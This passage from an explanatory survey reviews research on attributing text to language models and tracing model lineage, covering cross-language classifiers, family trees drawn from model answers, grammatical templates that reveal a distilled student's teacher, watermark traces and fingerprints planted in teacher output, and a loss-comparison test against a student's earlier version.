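| Rewriting a supplied passage | 35.9 |

The two lowest scores are for tasks in which the prompt supplies the content, as when Geng and colleagues had models polish abstracts. The classifier still identified Claude Haiku 4.5 in all 40 texts that combined notes and in 30 of the 40 rewritten passages, but it identified GPT-4.1 in only six and five, respectively. An investigator who can choose the prompts would do better to ask for advice than for an edit.

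### Other languages

Modarres and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate the prompts into Persian and Mandarin Chinese, and the eight models answered in those languages. Accuracy on raw text was 86.4% in Persian and 83.6% in Chinese, both higher than in English. The advantage was larger on the most heavily disguised text, where accuracy was 66.5% in Persian and 67.3% in Chinese, compared with 55.9% in English.

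A classifier trained in one language did far worse in another. The researchers left out the lexical features, which depend on the language, and accuracy with the remaining features ranged from 19.7% (trained on Persian, tested on English) to 39.0% (trained on English, tested on Chinese). Subtracting the average answer to each prompt raised accuracy to 44.8%–59.5%. Some of a model's fingerprint therefore carries over between languages, but it is easier to detect when all the models have answered the same question.

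In *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on news articles in 18 languages, written by people and seven older models. The best detectors reached an F1 score of 0.93 when trained on all the languages, compared with 0.125 for guessing. The best score across the 18 languages fell to 0.68 when the training text was only in Russian, 0.56 for Spanish and 0.43 for English. The researchers suggest that Russian's many word endings lead a detector to learn patterns that carry over better to other languages.

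La Cava and colleagues also found English text difficult to attribute, especially with their weaker detectors. They plausibly suggest that models' styles may converge in English because developers support it best. If so, an investigator might find clearer fingerprints by questioning models in another language, as long as all the samples were in that language.

Attribution across languages is difficult even with book-length texts. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains 928 books written by five recent models in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words each. With 10 to 30 training books per model, the best methods were at or near perfect accuracy within a language. Across languages, methods based on word counts or token statistics scored close to zero. Scores could fall below chance because the methods were allowed to abstain, and abstaining on a known model's book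 counted as a miss. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model trained for the task, kept some of its accuracy, but how much varied by language pair.

Greco and colleagues also left one model out of the training data at a time, to see whether the methods would reject its books or assign them to another model. With more training books, XLM-RoBERTa got worse at rejecting the unknown model's books in English, Italian and Chinese, possibly because it became overconfident. A simpler method that counts words and short phrases improved with more data and handled unknown models best in five of the six languages.

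## Family trees drawn from how models answer

A classifier only assigns a text to a model. To measure how alike models are, some researchers have given many models the same prompts, calculated a distance between each pair from their answers, and drawn the distances as a family tree. Some of what such a tree shows comes from the drawing method, so it doesn't directly answer a question about lineage.

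### Prompts as genes

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) borrows its method from population genetics. Geneticists compare two populations by how common each variant of a gene, or allele, is in each of them. PhyloLM treats a model as a population, a prompt as a gene, and the first few characters of the model's continuation as an allele. Two models are close if, given the same prompts, they produce each allele about equally often.

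Let P₁(a|g) be the share of model 1's continuations of prompt g that begin with the characters a, and P₂(a|g) the same for model 2. Their similarity is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where each sum covers every prompt and every continuation. S is 0 when the models have no continuation in common and 1 when their proportions are identical. The distance is D = −log S, so identical models are at distance 0.

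Suppose two models each continue "My favourite season is" ten times. Model A writes "spring" eight times and "autumn" twice, while model B writes "spring" four times and "autumn" six times. The top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, and the bottom is √(0.68 × 0.52), or about 0.595. The similarity is therefore 0.74, and the distance, using natural logarithms, is 0.30. A third model that always wrote "winter" would be infinitely far from both, which is one reason to use many prompts.

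Models divide words into tokens differently. One might produce "Biden" as a single token and another as "Bi" and "den", so Yax and colleagues compare the first four characters of each continuation instead of tokens. They also need prompts on which models disagree moderately. "May the force be with" would be useless because every model would add "you". They took lines from collections of mathematics and code, cut each off after 20 to 100 characters, and settled on 128 prompts with 32 continuations each.

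To turn the distances into a tree, they used neighbour joining, a standard algorithm in biology. It repeatedly joins two branches that are close to each other relative to their distance from everything else, until it has connected them all. They tested it on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose ancestry the developers had published. With the mathematics prompts, the tree matched the real one. With the code prompts, the branching was right but the root was in the wrong place.

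Yax and colleagues then applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear clusters. Meta's OPT, EleutherAI's Pythia, some Falcon models and some of OpenAI's GPT-3 models were mixed together, although they come from four developers. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the researchers suspect that the GPT-3 models were too. The distances also predicted about half the variation in models' benchmark scores, so they probably reflect ability as well as ancestry.

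### Whole answers as coordinates

Four characters show little about how an answer develops. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, used whole answers to 600 prompts, 100 from each of six public benchmarks. The software embeds each answer as a vector, joins the 600 vectors end to end, and compresses them to 128 numbers by multiplying them by a fixed grid of random numbers. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that this kind of random compression can roughly preserve the distances within a finite set of points. The 128 numbers are the model's "DNA", and the distance between two models is the straight-line distance between their DNA vectors.

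Wu and colleagues prove that this representation has a property they call inheritance, meaning that a model's descendants have vectors similar to its own. But their definition of descent includes only changes that alter a model's behaviour by less than a set amount. The theorem doesn't establish that a student will behave like its teacher, or that two models with similar vectors have a common ancestor.

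Among 305 models, Wu and colleagues found 83 pairs that Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, records as related. They added 83 random pairs, trained a classifier on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for PhyloLM and 59.3% for a rule that treats models from the same organisation as related. But each test used only about 33 pairs, and the random pairs were probably easy to classify because two models picked at random usually have little in common. When the researchers used only models that share one of Qwen's tokenizers, accuracy fell to 83.4%. About two thirds of those pairs were apparently related, so calling every pair related would have scored about 68%.

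The prompts don't need to make sense. Accuracy was 94.9% when Wu and colleagues replaced the benchmark questions with strings of 100 random words.

They attribute many of the classifier's false positives to gaps in Hugging Face's records. That explanation is reasonable for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, which share a developer. But the false positives also include Falcon-7B-Instruct paired with a Qwen coding model, and another coding model built on Qwen3 paired with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The classifier may have been wrong in those cases.

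The same caution applies to Microsoft's Orca-2-13B. Microsoft documents that the model descends from Llama but doesn't specify which version. It falls among Llama's chat models on Wu and colleagues' map, and they take this as a sign that Microsoft started from one of those. But training a base model to answer questions could have moved it to the same place.

### Repeated answers and sampling settings

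A model rarely answers a prompt in exactly the same way twice, so some of the distance between two models is due to chance. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) worked out how much in *DISTDNA*. They designed their method to check whether an online service is running the exact model version it advertises, which is a narrower task than tracing lineage.

DistDNA collects several answers to each prompt and embeds each one. In its simpler version, it averages the vectors for each prompt, measures the squared distance between two models' averages, and then takes the mean over all prompts. The other version also registers differences in how widely the answers are spread. With R answers per prompt from each model, the expected result is

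expected squared distance = true squared distance + (V₁ + V₂) / R

where V₁ and V₂ measure how much each model's answers vary around their average. Suppose the two models are identical and V is 0.4 for each. The true distance is zero, but the expected squared distance is 0.8 with one answer per prompt, 0.2 with four and 0.05 with sixteen.

This may explain an odd result in Wu and colleagues' study. After they trained a Llama model on just ten mathematics problems, its vector was 0.69 from the original model's, and after 10,000 problems the distance was still only 0.80. The models answered each prompt once, with some randomness, so two runs of the unaltered model would also have been some distance apart. Wu and colleagues also infer from the longer branches in their tree that Qwen and Gemma evolve faster than Llama, but a family whose answers vary more between runs would also have longer branches.

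When the number of answers is fixed, an investigator can identify a model more accurately by repeating a few prompts than by asking many prompts once. In a test with 30 models and 80 answers from each, Hu and colleagues identified the right model 92.4% of the time with 80 prompts asked once each, and 99.8% of the time with five prompts asked sixteen times each.

Repetition doesn't help when two sets of answers come from different sampling settings. Besides temperature, a common setting is top-p, which restricts the choice of token to the most probable ones, whose probabilities together reach p. Hu and colleagues collected answers from 41 models to 100 prompts of random Chinese text, with 32 runs at each of nine settings. They measured the differences as squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

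| Comparison | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Same model, temperature 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.909 |
| Same model, temperature 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.975 |
| Same model, temperature 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.992 |
| Same model, top-p 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.921 |
| Two models from one family | 0.943 |
| Two models from different families | 0.988 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that changing the temperature or top-p can alter a model's answers as much as switching to another model. Their figures support this for temperature but not for top-p, where even the largest change had less effect than switching to a model from the same family. Distances also cluster near the top of the scale. Two batches of answers from the same model at the same settings were 0.728 apart on average, although the true distance was zero.

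Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that a classifier could barely tell from a single text which sampling method had produced it. The two findings are compatible, because a difference that is almost invisible in one answer can become obvious over many. If a classifier is right 55% of the time on single answers, a majority vote over 101 independent answers would be right about 84% of the time, and over 1,001 answers more than 99.9%. Temperature also affects how much a model's answers differ from one another, which is visible only across several answers. Sampling settings therefore matter little for attributing a single text, but they can seriously distort the distances in a family tree. Investigators should sample all models at the same settings where possible.

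When the settings are unknown, DistDNA compares the new answers with eight sets of reference answers from each candidate, collected at different settings, and picks the candidate with the closest set. Across 115 mostly small open models and 36 settings, this was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 73.7% for LLM DNA and 61.3% for an adapted PhyloLM. Guessing would score under 1%. Adding a trained classifier raised DistDNA's accuracy to 89.9%. On a fresh set of answers, its closest-match accuracy fell to 72.1%, below the 76.7% of a simpler version that uses only averages.

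On 86 live online services, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, DistDNA identified the model correctly 86.8% of the time, and 63 of its 68 errors confused members of the same family. This suggests that the distances contain information about families. They are much less useful when the true model is missing from the candidates. With a distance limit intended to accept 95% of known models, DistDNA also accepted 83.5% of answers from unknown ones. A trained filter reduced that to 52.2%.

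### Trees of overused words

Sam Paech, who maintains the EQ-Bench language-model tests, draws trees from evidence that anyone can read, whereas an embedding distance doesn't show which habits two models share. *Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry* (Breunig, 2025) describes his method. Paech's software has each model produce creative writing and compiles a "slop profile" of the words and phrases that the model overuses or that set it apart. ("Slop" is slang for poor machine-made text.) A program from biology then infers a tree from the similarity of the profiles.

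The best-known use of these trees concerns R1-0528, DeepSeek's late May 2025 update of its reasoning model R1. According to Breunig, Paech's analysis showed that R1 had shifted sharply away from OpenAI's models and towards Google's Gemini. Breunig infers that DeepSeek had probably switched from OpenAI's models to Gemini to generate its synthetic training data.

A change between two releases is better evidence than a single resemblance, because habits that R1 had always shared with Gemini can't explain it. Something in the training presumably changed, and answers from Gemini are a plausible cause. But DeepSeek could have picked up Gemini's phrases from someone else's dataset, or from another model with similar habits. Breunig also notes that models are converging on the same favourites, such as the name "Elara" in fantasy stories, which was once more distinctive. As more models use a name,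 it becomes weaker evidence of where any one of them learned it.

Creative writing is also a narrow sample of what a reasoning model does. The tree might have changed just as much if DeepSeek had replaced only the fiction in its training data and kept the same sources for mathematics and code. The evidence supports a shift in R1's creative vocabulary towards Gemini's, and makes some training on Gemini's text more likely. It doesn't show how much of that text DeepSeek used or how the company obtained it.

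### What a tree leaves out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* defines a phylogeny as a reconstruction of evolutionary history. Neighbour joining will draw a tree from any table of distances, even distances between cities, so a tree is not in itself evidence of descent. Hu and colleagues warn that claims of shared ancestry need further evidence, such as documents or a comparison of weights, beyond similar answers.

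Biologists' trees normally place living species at the tips and extinct ancestors at the forks. A language model's ancestor is often still available and included in the sample. Mistral 7B is the common ancestor of OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha, but Yax and colleagues explain that the algorithm puts all three at the tips, as if they were cousins.

A more serious problem is that a tree gives each model only one line of descent. Suppose models A, B and C are unrelated, each at distance 4 from the others, and a student that learns equally from A and B ends up at distance 2 from each of them and 4 from C. No tree can show all these distances correctly. To put A, B and C at equal distances, a tree needs three branches of length 2 that meet in the middle. The only point at distance 2 from both A and B is that meeting point, which is also at distance 2 from C, so a tree that gets the other distances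 right places the student too close to C.

DeepSeek has released models with this kind of mixed ancestry, made by training Qwen models on answers from R1. Wu and colleagues' map places them near the Qwen3 cluster. That matches the origin of their weights, but someone relying on the map could miss that they were trained on R1's answers. The map couldn't have placed them beside R1, because the study only covered models up to 70 billion parameters and R1 is larger. Mixed ancestry is probably common, judging by the hundreds of training-data links that Adhikesaven and colleagues traced.

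A network that allowed several parents would suit these models better, but it would still need arrows from parent to child. Distances can't provide them, because the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A. Neighbour joining produces a tree without a root, so researchers have to choose one. Wu and colleagues put the root halfway along the longest path through the tree, which is reliable only if the branches have changed at similar rates. Their tree runs broadly from older designs to newer ones and from Llama 2 to Llama 3. However, they conclude that some families evolve faster than others, which undermines the assumption behind the root.

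Dates can sometimes show which of two models learned from the other, since a model can't learn from text that didn't exist when its developer trained it. But when two similar models are released a few months apart, dates alone can't show whether the later one learned from the earlier one or both learned from a third.

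## How a teacher's habits pass to its student

Researchers who train a student model themselves know which model taught it, so they can check what it picked up. Some have looked for habits that pass to the student by accident, such as a preference for certain sentence structures. Others have planted a signal in the teacher's answers so that the teacher's owner can later recognise a model trained on those answers.

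### Training data and original weights

Sun and colleagues tested whether a student's style comes mainly from the weights it started with or from the answers it later learned. They first trained two base models from different companies, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same UltraChat dialogues, which ChatGPT had written. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. They then trained two copies of Qwen2.5 7B, one on answers from Llama's instruct model and the other on answers from Gemma's. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

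Training on a teacher's answers can therefore remove most of the difference between two unrelated models or create a large difference between two identical ones. But Sun and colleagues didn't compare the students' text with the teachers', and some of the differences between the two Qwen copies may not exist between Llama and Gemma. The ATLAS test of six public students is better evidence that students resemble their own teachers, because ATLAS assigned most of each student's texts to its teacher's family.

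### Why shared wording is a poor guide

Wadhwa and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B as the five candidate teachers. The students were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Three of the seven datasets called for summaries, three for answers to multiple-choice questions, and one for responses to general instructions. For the multiple-choice questions, the teachers also wrote reasoning that led to the correct answer, and the students learned to reproduce both the reasoning and the answer.

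Wadhwa and colleagues found that two measures of text similarity did not reliably identify a student's teacher. They compared the student's text with each candidate's by counting shared words, and also with BERTScore, which uses embedding vectors so that words with similar meanings count as similar. When a student of Llama 3 8B answered science questions, its word-overlap score was 0.54 with its real teacher and 0.56 with both Llama 3 70B and Mixtral.

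They also tried to separate true teachers from false ones using only the similarity score. The average AUC was about 0.52. AUC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen true teacher above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The likely reason is that two summaries of the same news story share its names and facts, whoever wrote them. An overall similarity score mostly measures this shared content, which outweighs the few phrases that one teacher uses unusually often. Word sequences do contain evidence of the teacher, however. Wadhwa and colleagues trained a classifier on sequences of up to four words, so it could learn which ones mattered, and it identified the teacher far better than chance.

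### Templates of parts of speech

Their best method ignored the words and looked at the grammar. Software labels each word with its part of speech, as in this invented sentence:

| The | film | offers | a | quiet | reflection | on | grief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| determiner | noun | verb | determiner | adjective | noun | preposition | noun |

A template is a sequence of these labels, here four long. The sentence contains five templates, beginning with determiner–noun–verb–determiner and ending with adjective–noun–preposition–noun. "The study reports a sharp rise in asthma" contains the same five, although the two sentences share only the words "the" and "a". Templates can therefore reveal a preference for certain constructions in texts about unrelated subjects.

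Wadhwa and colleagues found the 50 most common templates in the five teachers' text and recorded which of them occurred in each answer. They trained a logistic regression to identify the teachers from these records, then tested it on the students' answers. The table compares its accuracy (in %) with that of two classifiers that used the words themselves. Chance accuracy is 20%.

| Dataset | BERT | Word sequences | Templates |
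|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 46 | 58 | 60 |
| Biomedical summaries | 55 | 68 | 71 |
| Film review summaries | 40 | 44 | 54 |
| Common-sense questions | 44 | 56 | 69 |
| Science questions | 38 | 48 | 51 |
| Questions about physical relationships | 35 | 50 | 59 |
| General instructions | 51 | 56 | 55 |

Templates did best on every dataset except general instructions, where word sequences were a point ahead. Their lead over word sequences was often small, and the classifier still got between 29% and 49% of the answers wrong. The conditions also suited the method, because GPT-2 had never been trained as an assistant and had little chat style of its own to obscure the teacher's.

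A majority vote over many answers helps if the classifier's errors are independent. But if a student consistently resembles the wrong candidate, more answers only make the investigator more confident in the mistake.

Some habits are obvious without a classifier. Rawat and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in all 200 of its answers to mathematics problems, about seven per answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of its answers. These markers depend on the prompt's wording, so a student of either model might not show them.

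### What remains after further training

Developers often train a student further before releasing it, and other people may train it more afterward. Jang and colleagues tested whether the teacher's habits survive the extra training. They took two of the Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and twelve public models that other groups had made from those two. Ten of the twelve had been trained further with rewards or self-play, without any new answers from R1.

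The template classifier predicted that R1 was the teacher of nine of the twelve models on each of two sets of mathematics prompts, but of only one on each of two sets of conversation prompts. Each prediction was for a whole model, so the errors were systematic and a majority vote would not have fixed them.

SCOUT, Jang and colleagues' own method, identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve students on all four sets. It correctly did not identify R1 as the teacher of the two Qwen models that predate the distillation. SCOUT also counts runs of three to five parts of speech, but it averages each candidate teacher's counts over all prompts to make a profile. It discards the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates, then measures how far the student's answers are from each profile.

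The most important step is the last one, where SCOUT compares each distance with what would be normal for that candidate:

Z = (student's distance from the candidate − other candidates' average distance from it) / spread of those other distances

Suppose a student is at distance 0.40 from candidate A and 0.45 from candidate B. The other candidates are on average 0.42 from A and 0.60 from B, both with a spread of 0.05. Z is then −0.4 for A and −3 for B. The student is about as close to A as other models are, but unusually close to B, so SCOUT selects B even though A is closer.

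The correction also discounts resemblance that arises because a candidate's style is close to the average, as ChatGPT's may have been in Sun and colleagues' experiment with missing authors.

The twelve models all descend from two students of one teacher, so they are less varied than their number suggests. R1 may also have unusually recognisable habits. Still, the result shows that a teacher's grammar can survive considerable later training, and that an investigator can detect it without the token probabilities or the earlier version of the student that likelihood methods require.

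### How a watermark works

A teacher model has accidental habits whether or not anyone planned for an investigation. To plant a fingerprint, by contrast, the teacher's owner must change how the teacher picks its words. Most designs start from the watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023).

Before the teacher picks a token, the software combines the tokens just before it with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, which makes them more likely to appear. The division changes with the preceding tokens, so a reader would see nothing odd. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green and a text has T tokens, of which G are green, the test statistic is

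z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance would produce. In the paper's example, a text contains 28 green tokens, when chance would produce 9. If the text is 36 tokens long and a quarter of the vocabulary is green, z is about 7.3, which is too high to be a coincidence.

### Traces of a watermark in a student

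Watermarking was originally meant to identify machine-written text. A common kind uses a secret key and the preceding words to pick a list of "green" words, which the model then favours. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the watermark. If a green word usually follows "the weather was" in the training data, the student learns to prefer that word there, without access to the key or the list.

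They had Llama 2 write 100,000 instructions with answers, and trained the first version of Llama on mixtures with different shares of watermarked text. Their tests produce a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the student had never learned from the teacher's text. How little watermarked text they could detect depended on their access to the student and on whether they knew which answers its developer had collected:

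| Access to the student | Collected answers known? | Watermarked share of training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Text only | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | No | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Text only | No | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

An investigator who has the student's weights can give it watermarked text and check which token it predicts at each point. This recreates the situations in which the student would have learned the preference. If the investigator can see only the text the student produces, they have to generate far more tokens and hope that those situations come up.

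The p-values are valid only if the test doesn't count the same evidence twice. When Sander and colleagues skipped this precaution, students that had not been trained on watermarked text produced an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the text-only test. The prompts were watermarked, so a student that repeated phrases from a prompt would appear to have the watermark. When they counted each combination of tokens only once and ignored those already in the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

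Whether a trace survives depends heavily on how many preceding tokens determine the lists. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, trained a Llama model on 200,000 watermarked answers from a Chinese model, GLM-4 9B. They tested the green-list watermark and SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that gives tokens secret scores and picks the next one through a series of knockout rounds. These are the median p-values for a million tokens of the student's text:

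| Preceding tokens used | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰ | Below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ |
| One | Below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ | Below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ |
| Two | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| Three | 0.14 | 0.64 |

A common word such as "the" appears many thousands of times in 200,000 answers, so the student has many chances to learn which words the key makes more likely to follow it. Most three-token sequences are rare, and Pan and colleagues found almost no trace of the watermark after the rarest ones.

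Tests can reveal more with better access to the student and its training data. *TextSeal* (2026) reports a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for its best test, which gave the student the texts it had trained on and recorded its predictions. To run this test, a teacher's owner would need the student's weights and a record of the answers that the student's developer had collected.

Traces also weaken when a student has several teachers, as many models do. Pan and colleagues trained one student on equal amounts of text from two teachers, one with each kind of watermark. The p-value for the green list rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸, and the one for SynthID-Text from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that a student can lose a watermark when its developer trains it further on ordinary text. Pan and colleagues also showed that a developer can remove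 the traces deliberately, so failing to find one is weak evidence that a model was not trained on a teacher's text.

A developer is unlikely to detect a watermark by looking at the student's performance. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), students trained on text from a watermarked teacher did as well on two mathematics tests as a student trained on unmarked text.

A planted signal can be a conversational behaviour instead of a bias in word choice. *Asking Back* (2026) tested one such mark on three families of student. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the student received none of the teacher's text, only the teacher's scores for the student's own answers. Those scores still passed on a mark, which appeared in the form of the student's answers and in how it solved problems. A model can evidently leave a trace in another just by grading its work, at least when the scores are designed to do so.

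### Antidistillation Fingerprinting

The green-list watermark raises the score of every green token equally, including words that a student would hardly ever use. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) instead favour the tokens that would most help to detect a student later.

The teacher's owner can't know which model a future student will be built on, so the method uses a proxy student, a small public model that stands in for it. At each step, the software estimates how much training the proxy on each possible token would raise its overall probability of producing green tokens. It then adjusts the teacher's score for token t in proportion to

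Δₜ = qₜ × (gₜ − L)

where qₜ is the probability that the proxy gives to the token, gₜ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and L is the proxy's total probability for all green tokens. Here is an invented case with only four possible tokens, so that L is 0.51:

| Token | List | Proxy's probability | Green-list adjustment | Antidistillation adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | Green | 0.50 | 1 | 0.245 |
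| thus | Red | 0.30 | 0 | −0.153 |
| then | Red | 0.19 | 0 | −0.097 |
| ergo | Green | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 |

The ordinary watermark boosts "ergo" as much as "so", which makes the text worse and teaches the student little. The new method works almost entirely by making "so" more likely and "thus" and "then" less likely.

The formula is an approximation. The exact calculation compares the direction in which training on token t would push the proxy's weights with the direction that would raise L. Doing this for every token in the vocabulary at every step would be far too slow, so Xu and colleagues assume that all directions of change in the proxy's token scores matter about equally, which reduces the comparison to the formula above. The assumption holds exactly only if training changes nothing but the proxy's last layer.

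To test a suspect, the owner gives it many pieces of text and measures g, the average probability that its next token is green. In these experiments half the vocabulary was green, so a model that had never learned from the teacher should score about 0.5. With n pieces of text and a score above 0.5, the p-value is

p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

If n is 10,000, p is about 0.0003 when g is 0.52 but 0.14 when g is 0.51, so a small difference in how well the student learned the signal changes p a lot.

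Xu and colleagues tested the method on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), conversations (OASST1) and short programming tasks (MBPP). For mathematics and conversation, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was either the same model or a Llama of similar size. For programming, they used Qwen models specialised in code. When the owner didn't know the student's training data, the new method gave stronger detection than the green list on all three datasets at the same quality of teacher output. In one GSM8K comparison with equal teacher accuracy, its p-value was 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the green list. When the owner did know the training data, the advantage mostly disappeared if the student differed from the proxy.

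They also measured how often the test was right, using 100 students trained on fingerprinted GSM8K answers and 100 trained on ordinary ones. In the most realistic case, the student was a different model from the proxy, and the owner could see only the student's text and didn't know its training data. With the threshold set so that the test flagged none of the 100 students trained on ordinary answers, the test caught 55% of those trained on fingerprinted answers, compared with 24% for the green list. No false alarms in 100 trials is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

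Fingerprinting considerably reduced the quality of the teacher's answers. The teacher solved about 80% of the problems with a weak fingerprint, 67% with the one used in the detection trial and 52% with a stronger one. Few companies would accept such a loss for all their customers. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the fingerprint only to requests that look like distillation attempts. The student might then learn from a mix of marked and unmarked answers, and in their experiments detection weakened as the share of marked answers fell.

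### Accidental and planted signals as evidence

The main advantage of a planted signal is its known false-positive rate. The owner chooses the key at random, so a model that never learned from the teacher's text should not favour that key's green tokens, whatever its own style. If the owner flags only models with a p-value below 0.01, they will flag at most 1% of innocent models. Xu and colleagues' results for 100 innocent students were consistent with this.

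No such guarantee exists for accidental habits. An investigator has to estimate the false-positive rate from models known not to have learned from the teacher, and the suspect model may differ from them in ways that make the estimate wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues' closed-set test doesn't provide a false-positive rate.

A low p-value makes coincidence unlikely, but there may still be an innocent explanation. A student could pick up the signal from a public dataset or, as Sander and colleagues mention, from paid annotators who quietly used the teacher to do their work. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* warns that someone could copy a model's watermark to damage its reputation. A copied watermark in training data could then point to the wrong teacher. Testing many models also makes false alarms more likely. An owner who checks 200 unrelated models at the 1% level should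 expect up to two.

A negative result is much less informative. A test that catches 55% of students misses 45%, so a negative result cuts the odds that a model was distilled by only a little more than half.

The other drawback of planted signals is that the owner must add them before the answers are collected. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act, and that other major developers would do the same. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* applies this to models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026. Anthropic's February accusation against three Chinese companies concerned earlier exchanges, so this watermark can't help settle it.

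Anthropic's watermark may not help much in future disputes either. It is a version of SynthID-Text in which the key and a few preceding words determine each choice, and Pan and colleagues found no trace of SynthID-Text in their student once the method used two preceding tokens. Anthropic's version also changes only the source of randomness, without favouring any word overall. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* found that students need a lot of text to learn watermarks that distort the output so little. But a company that collected millions of answers might have enough text, and a test with access to the student's weights might find what Pan and colleagues' text-only test missed.

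Outsiders would also have trouble checking the result, because AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys, as Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic plans to offer a detection service, but a test for watermark traces in a student model would still depend on the accuser's key. By contrast, anyone who can query the models can repeat a comparison of their grammar.

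## Comparing a model with its own earlier version

An investigator who has an earlier version of a suspected student can measure what has changed since. Suppose the newer version predicts one teacher's answers much better than the older version did, but predicts other models' answers only slightly better. Training on that teacher's answers would explain the difference. In July 2026, Rawat and colleagues turned this idea into a test that, unlike a watermark, needs no preparation by the teacher's owner.

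### How the score works

The investigator gives about 200 public problems to every candidate teacher and collects the answers. For each answer, they compute the loss under the suspected student and under its earlier version, which serves as the reference model. The score is

score = reference model's loss − student's loss

The candidate whose answers have the highest average score is the most likely teacher. Here are invented losses for two candidates:

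| | Teacher A's answers | Teacher B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's loss | 0.62 | 1.40 |
| Student's loss | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Score | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Training made B's answers much easier to predict but hardly changed how easy A's were, so the score points to B. An investigator who looked only at the student would pick A, because the student predicts A's answers more easily than B's. The reference model also predicts A's answers easily, perhaps because A writes in short, conventional sentences. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.30 means the student gives the tokens in B's answers about 35% more probability, on a geometric average, than the reference model does.

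The method adapts membership inference, which is used to estimate whether a model trained on a particular text. Researchers in that field had found that a reference model helps separate texts a model has seen from texts that are just easy to predict. Rawat and colleagues don't need any of the student's training data, because the preference they look for extends to the teacher's answers to problems outside that data.

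### Nineteen students with known teachers

To test the method, the researchers trained 24 students of their own. The teachers were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. With each teacher, the researchers trained four smaller models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, once on each of two sets of mostly mathematical problems. They kept the 19 students that had improved at mathematics and tested each on the problem set it hadn't trained on. The candidate teachers also included Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had taught none of the students.

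The table shows how often (in %) several methods identified the right teacher. Chance is 25%.

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B (7 students) | Qwen3-8B (6 students) | GPT-OSS-120B (6 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar answer length | 43 | 33 | 33 |
| Shared word sequences | 100 | 33 | 0 |
| Similar embedding vectors | 100 | 17 | 0 |
| Student's loss alone | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Student's loss compared with reference model's | 100 | 100 | 100 |

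Text similarity worked only for Llama's students, probably because Llama's numbered "Step" headings are easy to copy and recognise. The student's loss alone worked poorly for all three teachers. It identified the correct teacher for only two of the 19 students, which is worse than guessing. That would happen if the students had lower loss on another candidate's answers, regardless of which model had taught them.

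Using the reference model also improves text similarity, but not enough to make it reliable. When the researchers measured how much closer a student's wording had moved to each candidate's, accuracy rose from 33% to 67% for Qwen3-8B's students but reached only 17% for GPT-OSS's.

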